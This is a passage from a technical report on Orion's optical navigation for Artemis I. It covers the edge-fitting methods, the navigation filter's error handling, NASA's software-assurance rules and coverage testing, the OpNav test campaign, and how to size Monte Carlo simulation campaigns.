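Orion also carried a second method on Artemis I, based on work by Mortari, D'Souza and Zanetti (2017), in *Image Processing of Illuminated Ellipsoid*. The Christian-Robinson algorithm uses only the positions of the edge points, whereas this method fits a model to the brightness of all the pixels in a narrow band around the edge. For the Moon, the modelled brightness at a distance d from the centre of the disc is

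f = y_max + (y_min − y_max) / (1 + e^(k(R − d))).

The value of f is close to the Moon's brightness, y_max, well inside the disc and close to the sky's brightness, y_min, well outside it. R is the radius of the disc in pixels, and k sets how abruptly the brightness changes. The software adjusts these four numbers and the two coordinates of the disc's centre until the model matches the picture as closely as possible. For the Earth, it fits an ellipse instead of a circle.

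No formula gives the best fit directly, so the software starts from a guess and improves it in steps. On Orion, the first guess was the Christian-Robinson solution, and the method usually converged within five to ten steps.

The two methods agreed to within a few hundredths of a pixel on the main Moon pass of Artemis I. Inman and colleagues concluded that NASA could drop the iterative method for the Moon to save memory and computing time. They had not yet compared the two on pictures of the Earth. The agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it is a weak check on the measurement because both methods used the same pictures and camera calibration, and one started from the other's answer. An error in the calibration would have affected both.

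### Why a fraction of a pixel matters

OpNav measures direction much better than distance. At 252,000 kilometres, the Moon's radius spans an angle of 1,737 / 252,000 = 0.0069 radians, or about 1,420 arcseconds. At 28.2 arcseconds per pixel, that is about 50 pixels. An error of one pixel in the measured radius therefore changes the estimated distance by 2 per cent, or about 5,000 kilometres. An error of one pixel in the centre of the disc moves the estimated position sideways by only 34 kilometres.

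| Target and distance | Apparent radius | Range error from one pixel of radius | Sideways error from one pixel of centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 252,000 km | 50 pixels | 5,000 km | 34 km |
| Moon, 126,000 km | 101 pixels | 1,250 km | 17 km |
| Moon, 63,000 km | 202 pixels | 310 km | 9 km |
| Earth, 252,000 km | 185 pixels | 1,360 km | 34 km |

Halving the distance cuts the range error to a quarter, because the disc looks twice as large, which halves the percentage error, and each per cent of the distance is half as many kilometres. The Earth gives a more accurate range than the Moon at the same distance because it is larger.

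If the edge is located to within a tenth of a pixel, the range error at 252,000 kilometres falls from 5,000 kilometres to 500. That is still large, but averaging many pictures can reduce it. If each of 240 pictures has an independent random error of 500 kilometres, their average has an error of about 500/√240, or 32 kilometres. A series of pictures also shows how the position changes with time, which lets the filter estimate velocity.

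Averaging does not remove bias, and the Moon's terrain is one source of it. The height of the Moon's surface varies by about 2 kilometres, and the same hills and valleys form its visible edge throughout a pass. An edge that is 2 kilometres too high makes the Moon look 0.12 per cent too large, which causes an error of about 290 kilometres in the estimated distance at this range. In the main Moon pass of Artemis I, the measured radius scattered by only 0.03 pixels but was on average about a quarter of a pixel too small, a bias that more pictures of the same edge would hardly have reduced.

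The Earth poses a similar problem, because the software detects the top of the bright atmosphere instead of the ground. Apollo's astronauts had the same difficulty with their sextant. Before Artemis I, engineers added 35 kilometres to the Earth's radius to allow for the atmosphere, but the flight showed that this guess was about 10 kilometres too high.

Lighting also affects accuracy, because only the sunlit side of the disc has a usable edge. A slightly larger disc with its centre a little farther from the Sun can fit that arc almost as well as the true disc does. In their simulated pictures, Holt and colleagues found a random error in the Moon's estimated centre of about 0.15 pixels along the direction of the sunlight and 0.06 pixels across it, before adding the effect of terrain.

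The filter needs an estimate of how large all these errors are likely to be. Christian and Robinson's method provides a formula for the uncertainty in locating the edge. *Autonomous Navigation and Station-Keeping on Near-Rectilinear Halo Orbits* (Shimane, Berntorp and colleagues, 2025), which simulates the same algorithm in orbit around the Moon, adds a term for errors in the camera's attitude. The sideways effect of an attitude error grows in proportion to distance, so a filter that ignored it would give too much weight to distant sightings.

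### How a measurement changes the estimate

The navigation filter stores its uncertainty as a matrix P, called the covariance. P contains the square of each sigma, and it also records how the errors are linked. Another matrix, H, describes how the expected measurement would change if each number in the state changed. (This H is unrelated to the one in the Christian-Robinson algorithm.) R is the square of the measurement's own sigma. For a single measurement, such as the range, the Kalman update is

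K = PHᵀ / (HPHᵀ + R)

new estimate = old estimate + K × residual

new P = (I − KH)P,

where I is the identity matrix. K, the gain, sets how far each number in the state moves for a given residual.

Because of the links in P, a measurement of distance can also correct the velocity. In an invented example that ignores gravity, a spacecraft is moving directly away from the Moon, with a sigma of 75 kilometres in distance and 1 metre per second in speed. After it coasts for 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours), the speed error alone contributes 100 kilometres to the distance error, so the total sigma is √(75² + 100²) = 125 kilometres. The errors in distance and speed are now linked, since a spacecraft that is farther away than predicted has probably been moving faster than predicted.

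OpNav then measures the range with a sigma of 300 kilometres, equivalent to about a quarter of a pixel at 126,000 kilometres from the Moon. The predicted distance has a sigma of 125 kilometres, so the gain for distance is 125² / (125² + 300²), or 0.148. The gain for speed is the covariance of the distance and speed errors, 0.1 square kilometres per second, divided by the same denominator. If the measured range is 325 kilometres longer than predicted, the filter increases its estimates of distance by 48 kilometres and speed by 0.31 metres per second.

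One picture reduces the distance sigma only slightly, from 125 to 115 kilometres. A hundred pictures taken close together, with independent errors, would reduce it to 29 kilometres and reduce the speed sigma from 1 to 0.63 metres per second.

### Rejecting a bad measurement

Sullivan and D'Souza, in *Extended Kalman Filter Performance on the Artemis-1 Mission*, give the exact form of Orion's editing test. The filter rejects a measurement if

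|residual| > m × √(HPHᵀ + R).

The square root is the typical size of a residual, and engineers choose the factor m. In the example, the square root is √(125² + 300²) = 325 kilometres, so setting m to 3 gives a limit of 975 kilometres. The filter would accept the residual of 325 kilometres but reject one of 1,250 kilometres, which would result from misjudging the Moon's radius by a full pixel.

The test rejects good measurements when sigma is too small and accepts bad ones when it is too large, and one mistake can lead to the other.

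Suppose the invented spacecraft has gone so long without measurements that its distance sigma has grown to 1,000 kilometres, but its estimate happens to be correct. A faulty picture then gives a range 2,500 kilometres too long. The limit is 3 × √(1,000² + 300²), or about 3,130 kilometres, so the filter accepts the measurement. The gain is 0.92, so the estimate moves about 2,290 kilometres away from the correct value. The sigma still falls to 287 kilometres, because the filter's equations reduce it after any accepted measurement, even a faulty one.

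The next picture is accurate, but its residual is about 2,290 kilometres and the limit is now 3 × √(287² + 300²), or about 1,250 kilometres. The filter rejects the picture and will keep rejecting similar ones until its sigma has grown enough to raise the limit above their residuals. That takes too long during a landing. The Japanese company ispace lost a lander at the Moon in 2023 after the lander's software rejected correct altitude readings.

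Orion's filters use a safeguard called underweighting to slow the fall in sigma. When the predicted uncertainty is above a threshold, the filter replaces R with R + αHPHᵀ, where α is a positive number. With an α of 0.5 in the example, the faulty picture would move the estimate by about 1,570 kilometres and leave a sigma of 609 kilometres. The limit for the next picture would be about 2,040 kilometres, so the filter would accept the accurate measurement and begin to recover. Sullivan and D'Souza expected Orion to need underweighting mainly when GPS signals returned after a gap, but it works the same way with pictures.

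NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends some further protections:

- a command that overrides the editing test
- a way to reset the covariance without changing the estimate
- a backup trajectory that measurements have not altered, from which the filter can restart

Resetting the covariance would help the invented spacecraft, because with a larger sigma the filter would accept the accurate pictures again. But someone has to notice the problem and send the command. Sullivan and D'Souza point out that a run of rejections may mean either that the sensor has failed or that the filter has gone wrong. These faults call for opposite responses, and after a permanent communication loss the crew or an automatic rule would have to tell them apart without ground tracking.

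In the foreword to the second edition of *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), Robert Bishop warns that engineers sometimes use a filter without first studying its covariance thoroughly, which usually takes detailed simulation, and may then trust its estimates too much during the flight. Orion's record does not resolve this concern, because its filters rejected no measurements on Artemis I. That is a good sign for the sensors, but it provides little evidence of how the rejection test would handle a bad measurement.

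### Keeping an unproven camera at a distance

Orion has four types of filter: one for launch and re-entry, one for Earth orbit, one for flight between the Earth and Moon, and one for attitude. It also runs four navigation channels side by side, each producing its own estimate. Three use the same filter software with different sensors, and the fourth has no filter.

| Channel | Motion sensors | Corrections on Artemis I |
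|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inertial unit 1 | GPS receiver 1, star tracker 1 |
| 2 | Inertial unit 2 | GPS receiver 2, star tracker 2 |
| 3 | Inertial unit 3 | Best data from both GPS receivers and both star trackers, plus OpNav |
| 4 | One of the inertial units | None; periodically reset to match a filtered channel |

The inertial units contain accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure changes in motion. GPS is available only near the Earth. Farther out, an update from ground tracking replaces the filter's entire estimate of position and velocity, along with its uncertainty.

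Only channel 3 received OpNav measurements. Certifying OpNav was one aim of the flight, and NASA intended to navigate by its measurements only after a permanent loss of communication. If the camera had produced a plausible but wrong range, the error would have affected channel 3 but not channels 1 and 2. Engineers could have seen that the channels disagreed and overwritten the bad estimate with an update from the ground. Because the image software ran on the camera's own computer, a crash there would not by itself have stopped the main flight computers.

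This let NASA test OpNav in real conditions without depending on it. A flight filter used pictures the camera took during the mission, while ground tracking provided an independent estimate. According to Inman, engineers compared the OpNav-aided estimate with ground tracking after the certification passes, found the difference was within a limit they had set beforehand, and declared the system certified. From then on, OpNav would automatically have become the primary source of navigation if communication had been lost.

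The separation did not remove every risk. Each pass still turned the spacecraft away from its thermally stable attitude, whichever channel used the pictures. Channels 1 to 3 also shared their filter software, so a single fault in it could make all three fail. Detecting a bad measurement depended on ground contact. If Orion had lost contact before the first certification pass, it would have had to navigate home with a camera system whose position measurements had been tested only on the ground.

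## The software standard and how Orion's code was tested against it

NASA's confidence in OpNav before Artemis I rested on ground tests. NPR 7150.2, the agency's rules for software engineering, largely determined the scale of those tests. The amount of work the rules require depends on what the software is for and whether it could contribute to an accident.

NASA reissues the rules every few years under a new letter. OpNav's developers worked to revision B. The current version, revision D, took effect on 8 March 2022 and runs until 8 March 2027 (NASA, 2022). It includes two strict rules, on test coverage and complexity, that did not exist when the team wrote its code.

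### How use and hazard determine the work

NASA sorts software into six classes, A to F, mainly by what it does and how far people depend on it. Class A covers the software a crewed space mission needs to operate its vehicle, keep the crew alive or achieve its main objectives, including navigation. It also includes some ground software, such as the programs that send commands from mission control, but not everything that flies in space, such as the software in an astronaut's music player. NASA lists Orion's flight software as Class A.

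The same code for finding the edge of the Moon could fall into any of five classes, depending on its use. In *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA*, Tashakkor counts the requirements that apply to a project in each class.

| Class | Possible use of the code | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A | Navigating a crewed capsule | 101 |
| B | Navigating a robotic probe | 101 |
| C | A simulator for testing the capsule's software | 93 |
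| D | A tool for informal tests on the ground | 65 |
| E | A prototype for exploring the idea | 12 |

Class F is for business and office computing. Classes A and B have the same list of requirements, but a Class A developer needs a higher rating for its working practices.

A simulator gets a lower class than the software it tests, even though a mistake in the simulator could hide a mistake in the flight code. NASA's *Requirements Mapping Matrix*, which shows the requirements for each class, partly addresses this risk by requiring projects to use validated and accredited simulations when they qualify flight software.

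Hazard decides a separate question, which is whether the software is safety-critical. Under NASA-STD-8739.8, the agency's standard for software assurance and safety, software is safety-critical if it does at least one of these things:

- causes or contributes to a hazard
- controls or mitigates a hazard
- controls a safety-critical function
- limits the damage if an accident happens
- detects a dangerous state, reports it and corrects it

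Engineers have to use a hazard analysis to determine how OpNav affects safety, working out what could go wrong and what would prevent it. OpNav cannot fire an engine or open a valve, but it qualifies as a mitigation because NASA recognised that losing navigation updates from the ground could mean losing the crew at re-entry. It could also contribute to a hazard, because a wrong position could lead to a wrong engine burn.

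Safety-critical software in any class from A to D is subject to extra rules. Class E software cannot be safety-critical, so a prototype has to move up a class before anyone's safety depends on it.

A project can ask for relief from a requirement. The technical authority at a NASA centre can usually grant it, but some requests go to headquarters. If the change would increase the risk to people, those people (for Orion, the astronauts) or their official representative must formally accept that increase.

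### What NASA asks of a Class A project

A Class A developer must hold a current Maturity Level 3 rating under CMMI, an industry model of good software practice. A certified appraiser examines how the organisation plans, tracks and checks its work. OpNav's developers worked to this level. The rating applies to an organisation or team, so it is only indirect evidence about any particular program.

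NASA also requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for its most important projects and for any others that headquarters selects. An organisation separate from the developer examines the source code, data and other development products for problems. The project must respond to each issue and track it until it is closed. Only the agency's chief of safety, not the project manager, can approve an exception to the IV&V requirement.

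Independent verification and validation (IV&V) helps because developers who misread a requirement are likely to make the same mistake in the code and in the test, so the test will pass. Prokop's account of the OpNav campaign does not mention IV&V, although a separate team may have examined the software as part of the wider Orion programme.

Traceability means keeping a record that links each software requirement to the higher-level requirement behind it, the hazards it affects, the design, the code and the tests. The links must work in both directions. Following them forwards can reveal a requirement that nobody has tested, and following them backwards can reveal code that no requirement explains. NASA gives four possible explanations for code that the tests never reach:

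- someone forgot to write a requirement
- someone forgot to write a test
- the code serves no purpose
- the code is for a different configuration

NASA's *SWE-134*, a page in the agency's software handbook, sets out twelve design rules for safety-critical software. Several concern safe states, in which dangerous equipment is in a harmless condition. The software must start, restart and stop in a known safe state, move safely between states and be able to put the system into a safe one. A safe state is easier to picture for a fuel valve, which can close, than for navigation software. Sending no position may be harmless for a day but not on the approach to the atmosphere.

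The standard also forbids any single event or action in the software from starting a hazard. The software must reject commands that arrive out of order if carrying them out that way would be dangerous, and it must check that conditions are right before carrying out a safety-critical command. An operator must take at least two independent actions to override the software, which makes an accidental override less likely but takes time.

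The remaining rules deal with faults. The software must check its inputs and outputs, handle errors, detect unintended changes to its memory and respond to a problem before it becomes dangerous. In space, radiation can cause these memory changes. A program would break the rule on input checks if, for example, it divided by the number of edge points in a picture without first checking for zero.

Revision B contained the same twelve rules, plus two about labelling the safety-critical parts of the software. Assurance staff compare the code with the rules at every code inspection and major review. They also confirm that someone has tested any stored data or uploaded values that could affect a hazard.

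In further guidance, NASA advises programmers to avoid recursion, in which a function calls itself, and to give every loop a fixed limit. Orion's iterative method for measuring the Moon usually settled on an answer within five to ten steps. Without a limit, the program could run forever if the method never settled on an answer for a picture.

NASA's *SWE-220* records that revision D introduced a limit of 15 on the cyclomatic complexity of safety-critical components. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. Code without branches has a complexity of one, and each simple two-way branch adds one, so a function with 14 such branches is at the limit. Simpler code is easier to test thoroughly. A component can exceed the limit only with a reviewed waiver.

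### Testing a decision with three conditions

Revision D also requires safety-critical software to reach 100 per cent modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For every decision in the code, tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Civil aviation's DO-178C standard requires the same for its most critical software. NASA's *SWE-219* confirms that the rule first appeared in revision D, so OpNav's team did not have to meet it.

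NASA's *7.21*, another handbook page, works through the decision "(A or B) and C". A navigation program might use this logic to process a picture only if the Earth or the Moon is in view and the star trackers have supplied the camera's attitude. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations.

| Test | Earth in view | Moon in view | Attitude known | Process the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
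| 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 8 | No | No | No | No |

Running only tests 5 and 8 could miss a coding error, even though together they make every condition both true and false and produce both outcomes. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the program would require both the Earth and the Moon but still pass both tests.

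Tests 1 to 4 achieve MC/DC. Tests 1 and 4 differ only in whether the Earth is in view, tests 1 and 2 only in whether the Moon is in view, and tests 2 and 3 only in the attitude. The outcome changes in each pair. The program with the mistaken "and" would fail tests 2 and 4, because it would reject a picture of the Moon alone or the Earth alone.

A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for this kind of MC/DC. Prokop reported that OpNav had achieved full multiple condition coverage, which requires testing every combination of conditions, or 2ⁿ tests. That is eight tests instead of four for three conditions, and 1,024 instead of 11 for ten. NASA treats MC/DC as a compromise when testing every combination is impractical.

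The extra tests can find mistakes that MC/DC misses. Suppose the programmer writes the decision so that it accepts a picture with *exactly* one body in view. The program passes tests 1 to 4, because none of them shows the Earth and Moon together. It fails test 5, where it rejects a usable picture.

Taken literally, this means the OpNav team did more than NASA later required. That is open to some doubt, because the team measured its coverage with gcov, a free tool that could not measure MC/DC at the time. Prokop presented the results in February 2021, but the first attempt to add MC/DC to gcov came in March 2022, according to MaskRay's *Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) and compiler implementations*. Kvalsvik (2024) was still proposing the addition in *Add condition coverage (MC/DC)*.

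The team may have checked the combinations some other way, or it may have used "multiple condition coverage" loosely to mean a weaker measure. Checking by hand would have been feasible for a program this size. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst describes a five-step method for assessing MC/DC claims without a coverage tool.

Even complete coverage leaves a lot untested. Tests can make a condition such as "the Moon's radius is more than 50 pixels" both true and false without revealing that the programmer chose the wrong number or typed "at least" instead of "more than". NASA recommends testing just below, at and just above such a limit. Coverage also does little to catch arithmetic errors. Tests could run every branch of the program without revealing a wrong coefficient in the formula for locating the Moon's edge, unless they compared the result with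 a known answer.

European space projects use two standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, ECSS-E-ST-40 for software engineering and ECSS-Q-ST-80 for software product assurance. These tie the work more directly to hazard by sorting software into four criticality categories according to the worst consequence of its failure. Category A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and it requires full MC/DC. For category B, projects must run every statement and test both outcomes of every decision, but they can negotiate over MC/DC. OpNav would probably belong in category A, because its failure after a loss of communication could kill the crew.

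### The OpNav test campaign

NASA authorised the OpNav software project in October 2016 and took delivery in April 2018. The flight program has 8,800 lines of code, and the team wrote another 35,400 lines to test it.

| | Nominal | Off-nominal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | – | – | 2,769 |
| Verification tests | 16,618 | 1,935 | 18,553 |
| **All tests** | – | – | **21,322** |
| Images | 3,382 | 2,299 | 5,681 |

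A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself. OpNav's verification tests mostly used synthetic pictures, made by a graphics program called EDGE that drew the Earth or Moon as the camera would see it from a chosen position. The engineers therefore knew the exact range and direction, which they could not have known for a real photograph from space.

The nominal pictures showed what the camera should see during the planned mission, with different lighting and exposures. The off-nominal pictures contained problems such as stray light and radiation damage to the detector. They made up 40 per cent of the images but only about a tenth of the verification cases. This may be because a good picture gives several numbers to check, whereas the software may only need to reject a spoiled one.

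The 21,322 successful tests show how much the team checked, but they do not give a failure rate for flight. Engineers chose the cases to cover the requirements and did not draw them at random from the conditions Orion would meet. Many cases also shared the same pictures and the same assumptions about the camera.

Synthetic pictures fed directly into a program also bypass the lens, the detector and the cables. Engineers therefore tested two development cameras and a star tracker under the night sky in Denver and built a test rig with camera hardware at NASA's Johnson Space Center. NASA's *Orion Op Nav Testing* (2018) describes plans for an end-to-end test at Lockheed Martin, Orion's main contractor, using synthetic pictures on an 8K display. A display can test the whole chain of equipment, but its pictures still come from a model of the Earth or Moon.

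The team also held formal reviews and read through the code line by line.

| Review | Major issues | Minor issues |
|---|---|---|
| Software development plan | 1 | 6 |
| Software requirements | 4 | 21 |
| Critical design review | 7 | 11 |
| Code inspections | 49 | 305 |
| Verification test review | 0 | 7 |
| Test readiness review | 0 | 0 |

Code inspections found 354 of the 411 issues, including 49 of the 61 major ones. If the inspectors looked only at flight code, they found about 40 issues per thousand lines. Finding the four major issues in the requirements may have been just as valuable, because a mistake there can spread to the design, the code and the tests.

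The row for the test readiness review is empty, probably because earlier reviews had left little to find. Over eight months, the team had reviewed each verification test with everyone involved as soon as the test was finished. It then held a separate review of all the tests, which found seven minor issues. Prokop does not report how many faults the 21,322 test cases themselves exposed, so we can't tell from these figures whether testing or inspection found more faults.

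### When no answer is better than a wrong one

The OpNav team's rule of sending nothing rather than a result outside the accuracy limits usually does very little harm. Losing 40 of the 240 pictures in a full pass would increase the random error of the average by only about 10 per cent. A bad measurement can do much more harm because it can corrupt the navigation filter's estimate. A missing measurement is also easier to detect, because a simple timer can catch it, while a wrong range looks just like a correct one.

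The consequences are much worse if the software rejects every picture in a pass. Orion may then have to wait a day for the next pass, and after a permanent communication loss, controllers could not fill the gap with a ground tracking solution.

In that situation, a poor measurement might be better than none. Suppose the filter's distance estimate has a sigma of 1,000 kilometres, and OpNav's measurement has a sigma of 500 kilometres, which is above the limit of 300. Under the team's rule, OpNav would discard the measurement. If the filter used it with its proper weight, the estimate's sigma would fall to about 450 kilometres.

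This works only if the software can accurately estimate its measurement error. A blurred but otherwise normal picture might come with an accurate sigma of 500 kilometres. But if a solar panel has hidden part of the Moon's edge, the error could be almost any size, and a filter that relied on the stated sigma would produce a wrong estimate. The team's rule is therefore sensible for faults of unknown size. For pictures that are merely imprecise, a looser limit after a communication loss would be worth considering, but engineers would have to test that mode as carefully as the normal one.

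The rule is also easier to verify on the ground than to apply in flight. Engineers testing with a synthetic picture can compare the result with the true position, but in space the software has to estimate its own accuracy from signs such as too few edge points or a poor fit. Some errors leave no such sign. The wrong allowance for the height of the Earth's atmosphere, which the synthetic pictures had not revealed, could produce a neat edge and an incorrect range that the software would rate as accurate.

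### What the team would do differently

The team had planned to write two lines of test code for every line of flight code, but it needed four, which added almost 18,000 lines. Prokop writes that testing "yet again, was underscoped", and she recommends leaving slack in the schedule when a team takes new technology through the Class A process for the first time.

The developers started with a tool that generated code from MATLAB and Simulink models, but soon decided to write the program by hand in C. The hand-written code was easier to read and maintain, and it gave them more control over tests of unusual conditions. Engineers who had used only MATLAB learned C without much delay. Generating the code would not have spared them the verification work, since NASA requires the same checks for generated and hand-written code.

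One project cannot show that hand-written code is generally safer. OpNav was small enough for a team to read every line, and a different choice might be better for a program a hundred times larger. The developers also thought the project was too small to need a tool for keeping commands, requirements and tests consistent with the code, so they did it by hand and later regretted it.

Code inspections proved very useful, provided that the right people took part and had enough time. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, could not find what was missing from the software. For example, a tool might warn that a division could fail if the number of edge points is zero, but it would not flag that the program should also recognise a solar panel in front of the Moon if nobody had written code or a requirement for that case.

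### Errors that a sound process can miss

Missing code is a common cause of serious software failures, according to Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*. She studied 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90 per cent of them in aerospace. Additional code could have prevented 40 per cent of the incidents, and fewer than one in five involved an ordinary programming mistake.

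In one of the incidents, in 2007, F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment and their computers crashed, leaving them without navigation or communication. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement about the date line in advance. Without one, a team could have traced and tested all its requirements and still missed the fault. She thinks a realistic test flight or simulation would have been a better way to find it.

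The study also supports designing OpNav to fall silent rather than give wrong output. The software produced wrong or unexpected output in 85 per cent of the incidents and stopped or fell silent in only 15 per cent. Restarting would probably have fixed just one of the 47 cases of wrong output and three of the eight silent failures. It is therefore risky for a programme to rely on restarting the computer to deal with a navigation fault. A restart clears a temporary fault, but faulty code will usually fail in the same way when it receives the same input again.

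Separate backup software offers more protection, but perhaps less than hoped. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote several versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed together more often than independent programs would have, and using different programming languages would have made little difference. She concludes that a backup should have its own requirements and tests. A second navigation program written from OpNav's requirements could easily repeat the mistakes in them, such as the allowance for the atmosphere.

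That allowance is stored as data, and wrong data caused 16 per cent of the incidents in the study. A test can confirm that a program correctly adds 35 kilometres to the Earth's radius without showing that 35 is the right number. NASA's assurance rules call for tests of such values, but a useful test needs an independent source for the correct value.

These percentages are uncertain because Prokop and her colleagues judged in hindsight which faults extra code would have prevented, and they described some of their categories as subjective. The list also includes only failures that people noticed and documented. Accidents that code inspections prevented would not appear in it, so the study cannot show how much NPR 7150.2 reduces the risk. It does show that coverage measurements would often not detect the kinds of faults behind real accidents.

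OpNav also depends on Linux, which its team did not write and which is far larger than OpNav's own 8,800 lines of code. NASA requires reused software to pass tests as demanding as those for custom software. Tashakkor illustrates the risk of weaker testing with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996 after a number too large for its storage format disrupted its inertial navigation system. Project teams do not have to write all the tests for reused software, but they need evidence that it works in their application.

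Full MC/DC often cannot be achieved for a commercial operating system, and NASA accepts that projects commonly rely on the supplier's certification and the system's track record. Tashakkor adds that developers of a safety-critical application need to know how quickly Linux will respond. Response time matters less for OpNav than for a landing system because OpNav receives a picture only every 30 seconds. Prokop found no incident that began with an operating system, compiler or programming language, which suggests that the team's own requirements and data deserved more attention than Linux.

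The OpNav team considered the ground tests insufficient, and its test plan ended with a final validation on real images during the outbound leg of Artemis I. The camera took more than a thousand images of the Earth, the Moon and the stars on that flight.

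## What simulation runs and mathematical proofs can show

OpNav's ground tests checked results from thousands of single pictures against known answers. They could not show whether a capsule navigating by such pictures for several days would meet the atmosphere at a survivable angle. To find that out, engineers simulate the whole journey many times with different errors. For some properties they can also write a mathematical proof, which covers every case, including those nobody thought to simulate. Both methods rely on a description of the spacecraft and its sensors, and can give a convincing result even when that description is wrong.

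### A Monte Carlo campaign

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer flies the same mission over and over with randomly chosen errors. For a return from the Moon without ground contact, engineers might vary:

- the position and velocity errors at the moment contact ends
- the size and direction of each engine burn
- the small pushes from vents and thrusters
- the alignment of the camera and the noise in its pictures
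- the number of usable pictures in each pass

The simulated spacecraft moves according to the values drawn for that run, while the navigation software receives only simulated measurements. NASA ran simulations of this kind for its Hyper-X research aircraft, covering movement along all three axes and rotation about them.

Engineers have to decide what counts as a failure before running a simulation. On a return from the Moon, failures would include entering the atmosphere at an unsafe angle and running out of propellant. Navigators also check whether the navigation filter's sigma, the standard deviation it predicts for its errors, matches the actual errors. This is easy in a simulation because they know the true position. About three errors in a thousand should exceed three sigma. If fifty do, sigma is too small, even if every simulated capsule returns safely.

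A 3-sigma requirement usually means that 99.73 per cent of cases must succeed. One way to check it is to calculate the average and sigma of the results and see whether the range within three sigma of the average stays inside the limits. If the entry angle averages 6.5 degrees with a sigma of 0.12 degrees, that range is 6.14 to 6.86 degrees, which is inside Apollo 8's limits of 6.0 and 7.0.

That calculation assumes a bell curve, so it is safer to count the failures. If in one run in 200 the filter starts rejecting good pictures and the capsule comes in a degree too steep, the overall sigma rises only to about 0.14 degrees. The 3-sigma range still fits within the limits, but 0.5 per cent of the capsules miss the corridor, and the requirement allows only 0.27 per cent.

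Covariance analysis is a faster approximation. Engineers carry the filter's covariance matrix P through the mission once, without any random cases. Between measurements they use

P′ = ΦPΦᵀ + Q,

where Φ describes how errors at one moment turn into errors later, and Q adds the uncertainty from pushes that nobody can predict. At each planned measurement they apply the Kalman update, which needs the measurement's sigma but not its value. For the spacecraft coasting away from the Moon in the earlier example, one step gives the distance sigma of 125 kilometres, which a Monte Carlo campaign of 1,000 runs would typically miss by about 3 kilometres.

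The speed is useful early in a design, when engineers may want to compare hundreds of picture-taking schedules. But covariance analysis treats every effect as proportional to the error that causes it, and it usually leaves out yes-or-no events such as rejecting a picture. It would not reveal the one run in 200 described above, so engineers still need Monte Carlo runs for the design they choose.

### How many clean runs are enough

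*Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification* describes the usual test, which is to show with, say, 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle meets a requirement in at least a given percentage of cases. The remaining 10 per cent is the "consumer risk", the chance of accepting a design that falls short.

If a system works with probability R on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it works in all n runs is Rⁿ. A system with exactly that reliability, or a worse one, could pass by luck. To keep the chance of this down to 1 − C, where C is the confidence, engineers need

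Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest number of runs is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

To demonstrate a reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, the system must complete 2,995 runs without a failure (n = −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, rounded up). American test ranges require the same reliability and confidence for flight termination systems (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025, *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems*). A 3-sigma requirement at 90 per cent confidence takes 852 runs without a failure.

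Allowing for failures makes the campaign longer. If engineers plan to tolerate one failure, they need 4,742 runs for the first requirement and 1,440 for the second. They have to set the number in advance, because a team that keeps adding runs until the results look good will pass bad systems more often than the formula implies. If they correct a fault partway through, the count should start again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

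The formula's result also depends heavily on the tests being independent. OpNav's 21,322 successful tests would support a reliability of 0.99986 at 95 per cent confidence only if engineers had drawn them at random from flight conditions.

### Why more runs may not help

Before Artemis I, OpNav's software assumed that the bright edge of the Earth's atmosphere was 35 kilometres high. If a simulator draws the edge at the same height, the average range error will be zero however many cases engineers run. The real edge was about 10 kilometres lower, so in flight the software would overestimate every range measured from 252,000 kilometres by about 390 kilometres.

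Engineers could also vary the height at random, but they would have to interpret the results carefully. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that the true height is so far from the stored one that every capsule would miss the corridor. If the simulator draws a new height for each run, about 95 per cent of the runs succeed. Real capsules would all fly through the same atmosphere, so either nearly all of them would return safely or none would.

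Statisticians call this kind of ignorance epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to chance variation between flights. According to *Characterizing Epistemic Uncertainty for Launch Vehicle Designs*, standard Monte Carlo methods "significantly underestimate" it for launch vehicles. A better approach for the atmosphere would be to run a full campaign at each plausible height and require every campaign to pass, though this helps only with quantities that someone has recognized as uncertain.

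### From the desktop to the flight computer

Simulations also differ in how much of the real spacecraft they include. Engineers usually start with software-in-the-loop tests, which run the flight code on an ordinary computer with a simulated spacecraft. Next they move the code to the flight processor, which can expose problems with timing, memory and number formats. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, they connect real sensors or other equipment and feed them artificial signals in real time.

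Tests with hardware in the loop run in real time. Simulating a four-day return takes four days, so 2,995 runs on one test rig would take almost 33 years. An ordinary computer that simulated the flight a thousand times faster than real time would finish in 12 days, which is why the large sets of runs come from the least realistic tests.

*Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems (2025)* describes the staged testing of navigation software for VISORS, a formation-flying mission that needs relative positions accurate to less than a centimetre. The developers began with unit and interface tests, moved to software-in-the-loop tests and then to real-time hardware-in-the-loop tests, and linked each test to a requirement. Adding realism gradually makes a fault easier to trace, because only a few things have changed since the last successful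 test.

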